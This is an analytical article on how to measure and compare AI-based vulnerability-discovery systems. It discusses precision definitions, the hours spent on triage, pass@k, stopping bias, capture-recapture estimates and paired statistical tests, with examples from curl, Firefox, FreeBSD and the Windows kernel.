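Most of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions. Anthropic's true positive rate includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project commits to resisting) or affect code that is not usually reachable. The curl team would probably class many of these as just bugs. Its final count therefore shows that a "true positive" isn't always a vulnerability that the maintainer accepts, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's rate is wrong.

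Anthropic shares the blame for that confusion. It announced 45 security vulnerabilities in the subject line of its email to curl and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately in the message. The scanner thus had a category for ordinary bugs, but curl disagreed with the vulnerability label in 40 of the 45 cases. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Of the scanner's vulnerability reports, 80% turned out to be just bugs, compared with an average of about 43% of those sent to curl earlier in 2026. The fix proposed in the one completely wrong report would have replaced safe code with code that had the vulnerability described in the report.

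The two sets of findings also differ in severity. Anthropic's reviewers concentrate on findings rated high or critical, whereas the scanner rated 44 of the curl findings low and one medium. Curl's newly raised bar for low-severity vulnerabilities could therefore have affected almost every report in the batch. Help Net Security also reports that penetration testers (specialists authorized to attack systems to test their security) assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner made in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's disclosure criteria, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. All 97 were rated high or critical, so none of the 45 curl findings would have qualified for the check.

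Curl may be unusual, because other tools had already helped remove many of its easier flaws. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), a Japanese summary of Stenberg's earlier post about Mythos, the project had merged 200 to 300 bug fixes prompted by other AI tools in the preceding eight to ten months. The Mythos report from May described curl as one of the most heavily tested and audited C programs. It also called its five claimed vulnerabilities "confirmed" before anyone at curl had assessed them. The project rejected four of them, because three were limitations already described in its documentation and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

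Results from wolfSSL, a cryptography library, suggest that the pattern is not unique to curl. iXBT reports that wolfSSL's Todd Ouska counted two false findings among 74 reports from the scanner, and that five of the 74 had received CVEs. That means 97% of the reports were real and 7% had a CVE, although wolfSSL may publish more CVEs later. Like curl, wolfSSL is known for its security, so the results from these two projects don't show what the scanner would find in neglected code.

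| Findings | Human check before they were judged | Real problem | Narrower test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing candidates reviewed by November | None, but Anthropic chose the sample | 6,009 of 6,376 (94%) | Maintainers' verdicts not published |
| Firefox reports, early 2026 | Yes, for at least the first reports | 112 of 112 | 22 were vulnerabilities (20%) |
| Early OSS Scanner findings, high or critical | None reported | 96 of 97 (99%) | 85 met disclosure criteria (88%) |
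| OSS Scanner reports to curl | None | 41 of 45 (91%) | 5 were vulnerabilities (11%) |
| OSS Scanner reports to wolfSSL | None | 72 of 74 (97%) | 5 had CVEs (7%) |

All five sets have a high share of real problems, so if any real bug counts, the precision of the full Glasswing list is probably much nearer to 99.2% than to 7.5%. This evidence is indirect because the scanner may drop weak candidates before reporting, while the Glasswing list includes every distinct candidate from before triage. Results on the narrower tests range from 7% to 88%, but they can't be used for ranking because they differ in severity and in the test applied as well as in the system.

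### The hours spent on checking

Pesoli and colleagues estimated the cost of checking the 112 Firefox reports at $5,600 to $56,000, which corresponds to 56 to 224 hours of work. That is 2.5 to 10 hours for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities, or $400 to $4,000 for each of the 14 high-severity ones. Anthropic has not published what it spent on running the model. If it spent $5,000 to $20,000, a range Pesoli and colleagues assume for illustration, checking could cost more than the computing.

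Even these totals may leave out some work, because the 112 are only the reports that Anthropic submitted. If reviewers had examined and discarded another 112 candidates beforehand, the hours would have doubled, but the published figure of 22 out of 112 would have stayed the same.

The recipients' hours are harder to estimate, and nobody has published the actual figure. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that the first assessment of a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several members of a seven-person security team. Curl was then receiving three or four reports a week. At that rate, the scanner's 45 reports, which arrived in one morning, equaled 11 to 15 weeks of reports. If each took the half hour to two hours that Pesoli and colleagues assume, the total would be 22.5 to 90 hours, or 4.5 to 18 for each confirmed vulnerability. If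 each took eight hours of combined staff time, the total would be 360 hours, or 72 per confirmed vulnerability.

Pesoli and colleagues count maintainers' time in their cost model only for accepted findings, because they assume that someone else has already checked the reports. That assumption does not hold for OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review. At curl, the maintainers also had to assess the 40 reports that they did not accept as vulnerabilities. Leaving out those hours would make an unreviewed system look cheaper than a reviewed one, even though its developer has only shifted the checking to the maintainers.

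The time needed to handle a report also depends on the evidence supplied with it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it immediately. The curl reports came with reproducers (inputs or steps that trigger the fault) and often with patches. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves. Two systems with the same precision can therefore create very different amounts of work for maintainers.

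### The case for filtering, and for reporting it

Anyone who sends vulnerability reports to volunteers has good reason to filter them first. In its May update, Anthropic said it takes considerable care with its reports because maintainers already receive so many poor AI-generated ones. Maintainers can't simply ignore what they receive. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that AI-assisted reports are "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy, and that ignoring the real flaws among them would leave curl's users vulnerable. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says that the key maintainers feel overloaded by the volume, and that curl now takes low- and medium-severity reports as public issues so that more people can help.

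Cornelißen's site runs an AI bug-finding service that has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those findings. He attributes the difference from mass reporting to the review that every finding receives before a maintainer sees it, not to the model. This is some evidence that checking helps, but the service is small and he is describing his own product, so it does not prove that review caused the high fix rate. He acknowledges that the review takes time and limits how many findings the service can report.

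None of this justifies leaving the filtering out of the published results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Protecting users of unpatched software is a good reason to keep individual reports private, but not to withhold totals. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a developer can publish totals for runs, rejected candidates and checking hours across a whole campaign without revealing a sensitive exploit or a private prompt. The dashboard already shows how many candidates the firms reviewed and confirmed. Adding the reviewers' hours and the exact rule for choosing candidates would not help an attacker.

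### How to report filtered results

The simplest remedy is to publish results from before and after triage. For the invented systems above, A's results would be 20% before and 92% after, and B's would be 60% and 87%. A maintainer could then see that A's developer sends slightly cleaner reports, and a buyer could see that B's model needs much less help. For the earlier stages, a report should name every target the team tried, including those it dropped, and describe every hint and restart.

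Reviewers should also log their hours for each candidate, including the ones they reject. Pesoli and colleagues recommend separate totals for validation, impact assessment and maintainer review. These prevent a developer from appearing to save money by leaving the checking to the recipient. They also show whether a system's false candidates take minutes or days to dismiss.

When a study compares two systems, the reviewers should not know which system produced which candidate. Suppose each system produces 100 candidates, of which 50 are plainly real, 20 plainly false and 30 debatable. A reviewer who expects the more famous system to be right might accept 20 of its debatable candidates and only 10 of the other's. The more famous system would then score 70% and the other 60%, although their output was equally good. To prevent this, an organizer can pool the candidates, remove the system names,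 shuffle the order and have two people judge each candidate independently.

Writing style can reveal a report's source. To hide it, an organizer could rewrite every report to a common template, with the same headings and a word limit, and attach the reproducer in a standard form. Mixing in known flaws and known false alarms would let the organizer estimate s and f, the reviewers' error rates. The organizer can also ask the reviewers to guess which system wrote each report. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the review was not really blind, and the published comparison should include that result.

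## How the number of attempts changes the results

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, cost under $50. The campaign also produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

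### Cost per run, per finding and per campaign

The same campaign can yield very different prices for finding a flaw.

| What the price covers | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The successful run | As reported | Under $50 |
| An average run | $20,000 / 1,000 | Under $20 |
| An average finding | $20,000 / 48 to $20,000 / 24 | Under $417 to $833 |
| The whole campaign | As reported | Under $20,000 |

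The range for the average cost per finding comes from Pesoli and colleagues, who read "several dozen" as 24 to 48. They also object to the phrase "$20,000 bug", which assigns the cost of the whole campaign to one flaw, as if the other findings were worthless. None of these prices includes the time people spent checking the results.

A team that plans to search a similar operating system should budget for a whole campaign, since it will pay for the failed runs too. If it values every finding, it can use the cost per finding, although that rises if some findings prove to be duplicates or too minor to matter. If it wants only another flaw as serious as the remote crash, it can infer very little from one example. Even if campaigns of this size found one such flaw on average, about 37% of them would find none, assuming the discoveries are independent.

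### The chance of success in several runs

Suppose that each run has the same probability p of finding a particular flaw, and that one run's result does not affect another's. All k runs miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in each run, it will miss the flaw in all of three runs 99.7% of the time, but will find it at least once in a thousand runs 63% of the time. A tester who runs a rival model three times on such a flaw and finds nothing has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the rival is worse.

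In the OpenBSD search, Anthropic told each run to concentrate on a different file, partly so that the model would not find the same bug hundreds of times. Perhaps only a few runs read the relevant code closely, and their chance of finding the remote crash may have been much higher than 0.001. The result therefore does not mean that p was 0.001 for that bug. When the probability differs between runs, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where pᵢ is the chance that run i succeeds.

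A similar calculation shows how much a series of failures can rule out. The usual one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The code-security company Semgrep used eight runs in its tests. A system that fails eight times in a row might still succeed in almost one in three attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% or more takes about 3,000 failures in a row. A report that a model "could not find" a flaw therefore needs to state how many times the model tried.

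### Heelan's hundred runs

Few people have published the results of every run in a repeated experiment. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives the results of 100 runs of OpenAI's o3 model on code from ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. Heelan already knew that the code contained a use-after-free. He gave the model about 3,300 lines, told it to look for that type of flaw, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code.

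The model found the known flaw in eight runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102 rather than 100, so he may have miscounted slightly, or some runs may have contained more than one report. Eight of the 36 reports, or 22%, were correct. If about 8% of runs find the flaw, a team would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it, and would have to dismiss about ten false reports.

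Two older Anthropic models did worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but 100 runs each are too few to establish that. Two equally good models would differ by at least five successes by chance about one time in five. Sonnet 3.5's result is compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, the rate he measured for Sonnet 3.7. Only the gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is too large to attribute to chance.

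Heelan then ran o3 another 100 times on about 12,000 lines, and it found the known flaw once. Chance alone would also produce a drop this large from eight successes less than 4% of the time. While reading the other outputs, he noticed a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw, which became CVE-2025-37899. If only one of the 100 outputs contained that report, stopping after ten runs would have given him a 10% chance of seeing it.

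Heelan puts the ratio of useful reports to noise in this case at about 1 to 50. But in a reply to a reader, he compares the model to a fuzzer and argues that even 99% nonsense would be acceptable to someone with a reliable way to verify the results. That is a good argument for making many runs when a program can test each report automatically. Heelan, however, had no such test and had to judge the reports by reading them. He admits that with so many false positives, he might not have read each report carefully enough to notice everything useful in it.

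### Why best-of-k and a single run are not comparable

Researchers who test models on programming problems often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. A tester makes n runs, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates

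pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, so its chance of at least one success in two runs is 75%. If a tester makes two runs, both fail a quarter of the time, and this method gives 0%. Half the time exactly one succeeds, and it gives 75%. A quarter of the time both succeed, and it gives 100%. On average, its estimate is 62.5%. The standard estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, which averages to the correct 75%.

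Applied to Heelan's first experiment, the estimator gives these results:

| Runs allowed | o3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 10 | 58% | 27% |
| 30 | 95% | 66% |

With equal numbers of runs, o3 scores higher in every row. But if o3 had ten runs and Sonnet 3.7 had thirty, their scores would be 58% and 66%, and Sonnet 3.7 would appear to be the better model. Comparing a best-of-30 result with a single run would exaggerate the difference even more.

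In Chen and colleagues' tests, one version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts, and tests to pick out a correct answer, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the answer in which the model was most confident, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on having a reliable way to recognize a correct answer. In a vulnerability search, a crash test can sometimes do this. Otherwise people have to check the answers, and pass@k does not include their time.

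*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes independent attempts at the same prompt, and enough of them relative to k. Runs on different files do not meet the first condition, and neither do runs that can read notes left by earlier ones. Attempts counted together also need to be similar in length. Two systems limited to ten runs each do not have equal budgets if one system's runs last ten times as long.

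When a test covers several flaws, the tester should calculate pass@k for each flaw and average the results, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) does for programming problems. Suppose a test contains ten flaws. System A has a 20% chance of finding each one in any run, while system B always finds the same three and never finds the other seven. With one run, A's average is 20% and B's is 30%. A's average rises to 36% with two runs and 89% with ten, while B's stays at 30%. A buyer should therefore choose B for a single run and A for two or more.

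The best settings can also change with the number of attempts. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best single-attempt results at a temperature of 0.2 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). For 100 attempts, the best temperature was 0.8, because more varied attempts were more likely to include a correct one. A system tuned for single attempts could therefore do badly in a comparison based on 100.

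### Stopping after a success

A defender who has found a flaw has little reason to keep paying for runs that look for it. But stopping at the first success distorts the measured success rate. Suppose a system's true rate is 10%, and a team runs it until it succeeds. One time in ten, the first run succeeds and the team reports a rate of 100%. If the second run is the first to succeed, the team reports 50%, and so on. Over many such experiments, the average reported rate is

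p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p) = 0.10 × 2.303 / 0.90 = 26%

which is more than two and a half times the true rate. To avoid the problem, a team can fix the number of runs in advance and complete them all, whatever happens. It can also combine many searches and divide the total successes by the total runs, which removes most of the bias.

Stopping rules matter even more in comparisons between systems. For example, a vendor might run its own system on a flaw up to 20 times, stopping when it succeeds, but run a competitor's system only three times. If both succeed in 10% of runs, the vendor's system will find the flaw 88% of the time and the competitor's 27% of the time.

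Leaving out failed runs has a similar effect, and it can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose 100 teams each make ten runs, and each run has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one team finds it is 63%. That team can truthfully announce that its model found the flaw within ten runs, and the teams that failed probably won't publish anything. Readers might then conclude that ten runs are usually enough, even though any one team's ten runs have only a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

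For these reasons, Pesoli and colleagues want reports to include the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones and the time to the first useful finding.

### Discovery curves and the choice of budget

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws found against the budget spent. Unlike a single total, it shows whether a system was still finding flaws when the budget ran out.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for seven models. Each model searched 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to the source code. This made 84 campaigns, each a single run that ended after 3 million output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes). The models submitted 334 reports. An automated judge, with some human corrections, rejected 58 and classed 28 as valid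 duplicates, which left 248 that were unique among the same model's reports. A flaw that two models found counts twice in that total.

In the table below, the figures for 2 million tokens come from subtracting what each model found in its last million.

| Model | Flaws by 2 million tokens per campaign | Flaws by 3 million | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
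| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 4 | $92 | $23 |

GLM was one flaw ahead of Kimi at 2 million tokens and two behind at 3 million. The top four models kept the same order throughout, and Kim and colleagues note that 1 million tokens would have been enough to establish that order, but the gaps between those models changed. Sol had found 2.8 times as many flaws as Grok after 1 million tokens and 4.6 times as many after 3 million. Grok found 18 flaws in its first million tokens, six in its second million and one in its third, while Sol found 51, 22 and 43. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens might have assumed that Sol was running out of flaws to find.

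Extra budget can also reduce precision. Grok submitted 18 reports in its first million tokens, and all of them described unique flaws. It submitted 12 in its last million, and only one described a unique flaw. Its 60% precision over the whole campaign is an average over periods as different as these.

Measuring the budget in dollars changes the ranking much more. DeepSeek found 19 flaws for $208, and Grok found 25 for $4,120. Luna found the fewest flaws but had the second-lowest cost per flaw. Spending $4,120 on DeepSeek would not necessarily produce nearly 400 flaws at $11 each. The model found only two new ones in its last million tokens, so most of the extra money might pay for repeats. New campaigns might do better than longer ones because they start afresh, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

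Each model had only one campaign per component, so small differences in the table may be due to luck. A shorter version of the test was repeated with Sol, using three different code-analysis tools. For a given tool, the highest and lowest of three totals differed by as much as 21% of their average. If Kimi and GLM vary as much, their totals could shift by about three flaws, more than the gap between them. Sol's lead is far too large to be explained by this variation. Sol was also the judge, and an OpenAI grant supported the experiments, which might raise suspicion of bias. But in tests on reports with known answers, Claude Opus 5 reached the same majority verdict as Sol in all but one case.

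The number of attempts also affects the oracle. The judge replayed the crash in each report four times and counted one success as enough. For 62 of the 248 flaws, the main report's crash occurred in only some of the replays. With only one replay per crash, the judge would have wrongly rejected some of these crashes.

### What overlap between runs says about missed flaws

A third identical run will probably add little if the first two report the same flaws, but many flaws may remain undiscovered if the first two report different ones. For example, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, a 2026 study of context in vulnerability discovery, reports that an average run recovered roughly 68% to 91% of the validated flaws that the same model found in two runs.

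*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a larger test, in which the same small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, scanned an old version of the Python image library Pillow ten times. Each scan reported a similar number of findings, between 125 and 147, but only 56 of the 243 different findings appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one. A typical scan contained 55% of the combined total, three scans together contained 76%, and five contained 86%. The model examined the same pieces of code each time, and nearly all the variation arose because it judged them differently from one scan to the next.

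The number of attempts affects comparisons between cheap and expensive models. One scan with the larger GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported 127 findings. Five scans with gpt-5-mini would cost about $805 and report about 208 different findings on average. The two models look almost equal per scan, but the smaller one reports many more findings per dollar. But nobody confirmed these findings, so the extra ones may include many false alarms.

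Findings that appear only once also help predict what another scan would add. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a search for new species and borrows the Good–Turing estimator from ecology. The estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings, which gives the chance that the next sighting will be a new species. The ten Pillow scans produced 1,343 reports, counting repeats, and 55 findings appeared only once, so the chance that the next report would be new is about 55 / 1,343, or 4%. An eleventh scan of average size would therefore add five or six new findings.

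A finding can recur in every scan and still be false. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each. Their reference set was the findings of a conventional code scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. When a configuration reported a flaw that was in the reference set, it usually did so in all five scans (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 findings outside the set, 80 appeared in only one of the five scans. But in one project, all 25 scans wrongly reported a database flaw in a function that never contacts a database. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that was probably real but that Snyk's scanner had missed.

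### Estimating the total by capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch carry marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose one system finds 60 confirmed flaws, a second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second system found half of the first one's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws in the program, its 50 imply a total of 100:

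estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the systems found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different flaws, so the estimate suggests that they missed 20.

The method assumes that each system is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other found it. That assumption fails when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both systems tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the program contains 50 easy flaws and 250 hard ones. The first system finds 40 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and the second finds 36 and 14. If the systems work independently within each group, they should share about 40 × 36 / 50 = 28.8 easy flaws and 20 × 14 / 250 = 1.1 hard ones, or about 30 in all. The lists again contain 60 and 50 flaws with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100, which implies that the systems missed 20 flaws. They actually missed 220 of the 300.

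The Pillow scans show the same error in real data. An average scan reported 134 findings, and a second added 32, so two scans shared about 102. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 134 × 134 / 102 = 176, yet the ten scans together reported 243. The Chao2 method, which uses all ten scans and allows for differences in difficulty, estimates about 302. That is an estimate of what this scanner could report, not of the vulnerabilities in Pillow. The old version contained 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed. The scanner's earlier stages excluded 16 of these before any code reached the model, so repeat scans would not have found them.

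The Windows results also suggest that many flaws remain. The seven models found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later, but only 16 of these appeared in more than one model's reports. The models had also missed most of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed during those nine months. The fixes for only 58 of them blocked crashes reported in the experiment.

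A capture-recapture estimate can also be too high. If one system specializes in memory errors and the other in missing permission checks, they will share few flaws even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. False alarms can also raise the estimate, because two systems often produce different ones. If 20 findings on each list in the first example were false and none of those appeared on both lists, removing them would leave 40 and 30 real findings, with 30 shared, and the estimated total would fall from 100 to 40.

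## Paired and unpaired comparisons

The overlap between two systems' findings also helps to decide which system is better. In a paired comparison, both systems search the same targets under the same conditions, and the tester compares the results target by target. An unpaired comparison uses findings from different code, or from the same program at different times. Campaigns on live software usually allow only unpaired comparisons, because developers keep changing the code and fixing reported flaws.

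### What an unpaired comparison mixes together

Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview found over ten times as many Firefox vulnerabilities as Claude Opus 4.6 rests on an unpaired comparison. The two models searched different versions of the browser, and Mozilla had already fixed most of the flaws Opus found. This put Mythos at a disadvantage, because the easier flaws were more likely to be gone. Other differences may have helped it. Anthropic's researchers ran the first search and Mozilla ran the second, perhaps with a different scaffold and many more runs, and the two totals may not use the same definition of a vulnerability. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the fixes to Mythos "and other AI models". A better model probably explains part of such a large increase, but how much can't be determined from the totals.

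The difficulty of the target can affect results more than the choice of system. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that AISLE's system earned 38 CVEs in OpenEMR, medical-records software, and three in FreeBSD. A rival system that was no better but searched only OpenEMR could therefore earn more than twelve times AISLE's FreeBSD total.

Leaderboards have the same weakness. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* cites a ranking by a UC Berkeley academic group that puts AISLE first in three of eight categories, ahead of Anthropic and Google. The group counts public CVEs, but each organization chose its own software to search and how much to spend. Maintainers' standards also differ between projects and over time.

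### Equal totals, different flaws

Fort counts three FreeBSD CVEs for Anthropic and three for his own company, AISLE, in the spring of 2026, and concludes that AISLE's system matches Anthropic's Mythos there. The two sets have no flaw in common, so anyone who had relied on one system alone would have missed half of the six. Anthropic's three were in the kernel. Two of AISLE's were in the program that obtains a network address, and the third was in a library for passing data between processes.

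A three-to-three split is also weak evidence that the systems are equally good. The 95% interval for AISLE's share of the six flaws is 12% to 88%, so either system could be finding flaws at about seven times the other's rate.

The tie also depends on which dates are counted. FreeBSD published one of Anthropic's three flaws in March, and Fort includes it for fairness, since counting only April would put AISLE ahead three to two. Both companies had more FreeBSD findings awaiting publication, and AISLE had over ten. Mythos may not have found all three of Anthropic's flaws. The official credits list only "Claude", and in *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the FreeBSD developer cracauer@ could not tell whether the two April flaws came from Mythos or from a publicly available model.

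### A worked example with 100 flaws

Suppose a tester has a list of 100 known flaws and gives each system one run on each. A finds 33 and B finds 22. The full results look like this:

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| A missed it | 3 | 64 | 67 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

A tester who looked only at the totals might use the standard test for two separate groups. It combines the two success rates (55 successes in 200 runs, or 27.5%) and asks how large a difference chance would produce:

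standard error = √(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.063

z = (0.33 − 0.22) / 0.063 = 1.74, which gives p ≈ 0.08

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. This value is not below 0.05, so by this test A's lead could easily be luck.

McNemar's test uses the pairing. Both systems found 19 of the flaws and both missed 64, and those 83 flaws can't favor either system. The test looks only at the 17 on which the systems disagree. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance that 17 tosses split 14 to 3, or more unevenly, in either direction is

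p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + C(17,2) + C(17,3)] / 2^17 = 2 × 834 / 131,072 = 0.013

The same results now count as fairly strong evidence for A. The unpaired test assumes that each system received its own random sample of 100 flaws, so A might have done better only because its sample was easier. Here both systems were tested on the same flaws, so an easy list would have helped both. If their successes were independent, both systems would have found about 33 × 22 / 100 = 7 of the same flaws. They share 19, which means that difficulty explains much of the variation, and pairing removes that part. The 95% interval for A's lead is 3 to 19 percentage points with pairing, compared with −1 to 23 without it.

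The test remains valid even though chance affects the results of single runs. Some of the 17 disagreements would probably reverse if the tester repeated every run, but if the systems were equally good, chance would favor each about equally often.

A reader can't do this calculation from the totals, because scores of 33 and 22 could overlap by anywhere from 0 to 22 flaws. With no overlap, McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.18, and with the largest possible overlap it gives p ≈ 0.001. Readers can do a paired analysis only if the tester publishes the result for each flaw, or at least the four numbers inside the table.

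### When pairing does not help

If A and B shared only the seven flaws expected by chance, their results would differ on 41, split 26 to 15. McNemar's exact test then gives p ≈ 0.12, and the equivalent exact test for separate groups gives 0.11. Pairing gains nothing here because how hard a flaw is for one system does not predict how hard it is for the other. If the systems specialize in different kinds of flaw and overlap less than expected by chance, the paired test gives weaker evidence than the unpaired one, but it is still the right test because the unpaired one would overstate the evidence.

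A paired comparison may also have too few disagreements to reach statistical significance. In OpenSSL's security release of April 2026, Fort counts five CVE credits for AISLE and one for Anthropic, which he calls a 5-to-1 result. Anthropic's CVE was also one of AISLE's five, and AISLE had reported it 63 days earlier. The systems therefore disagree on four flaws, all in AISLE's favor, and the two-sided test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. With five or fewer disagreements, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 even if they all favor the same system. Fort also accepts that outsiders can't know whether Anthropic searched all of OpenSSL.

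A paired test adds little when the gap between two models is large, but it can determine whether a small gap is significant. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports results on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce a known flaw from a short description. Each model attempted each of the 1,507 tasks once. Mythos Preview scored 83%, Opus 4.6 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65%. The 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus is about ten standard errors, so even an unpaired test leaves no real doubt. For the two-point gap between Opus and Sonnet, an unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.25, but a paired test would give p < 0.05 if the two models had different outcomes on fewer than about 230 tasks. The card gives only totals, so readers can't run the paired test.

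No statistical test can correct for a biased list of flaws. If the 100 flaws in the example had come from A's own earlier campaigns, A would have had an advantage, and McNemar's test could not have distinguished that advantage from skill. Nor can the test separate skill from the effect of a larger budget or a better scaffold on one side.

### Scans that follow one another

The order of two scans can make either system look better. Suppose A scans the program with the 100 flaws first, and the developers fix the 33 that it finds. B then scans the repaired program and finds three flaws that A missed. B's vendor can truthfully announce three new vulnerabilities in code that A had already searched, although A is the better system. If B had gone first, A's vendor could have announced 14.

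In a successive scan, one system scans the code, its findings are fixed, and a second system scans what remains. The second system appears better whichever system goes first, because the remaining flaws are all ones the first missed. This design shows how many flaws the first system found and how many more the second found. It can't show how many of the first system's findings the second would also have made, because those flaws were fixed before the second scan.

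The history of curl contains several such scans:

| Date | System | Reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | AISLE | 29 valid findings | 5 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 |
| By 24 June 2026 | AISLE | Total not published | 6 |
| By 24 August 2026 | Mythos | None remaining | 0 |
| From 24 August 2026 | AISLE | 29 reports | 6 within days |
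| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 |

AISLE (2026) treats the June result as further evidence that its system can outperform frontier models. That month's curl release fixed 18 CVEs, of which six came from AISLE, three from the next AI company, and one each from researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. One of AISLE's six was over 25 years old, so it was in the code that Mythos searched in May, which shows that the May scan was incomplete.

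The comparison on curl doesn't show that AISLE's system was better than Mythos. AISLE first searched curl in 2025, before other tools had removed many of the easier flaws, while Mythos searched it afterwards. Stenberg writes that the earlier tools' larger totals are "only natural" for this reason, but he saw no evidence in the May report that the Mythos setup found flaws at a more advanced level than its predecessors. AISLE can make the same argument about its June and August searches, when the remaining flaws were even harder to find. Nobody ran both systems on the version of curl from before any of these fixes, so neither side can establish which system is better.

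The August sequence is better evidence. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could not find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then scanned the code and filed 29 reports, and the curl team published CVEs for six of them. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) argues that AISLE could not have picked a weak baseline afterwards, because Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE started. Curl's maintainers, not AISLE, decided which reports were vulnerabilities, and the models could not have memorized the answers, because nobody had published them. The code can hardly have changed much within a few days, so Mythos, as curl was using it, had missed at least six flaws that another system could find.

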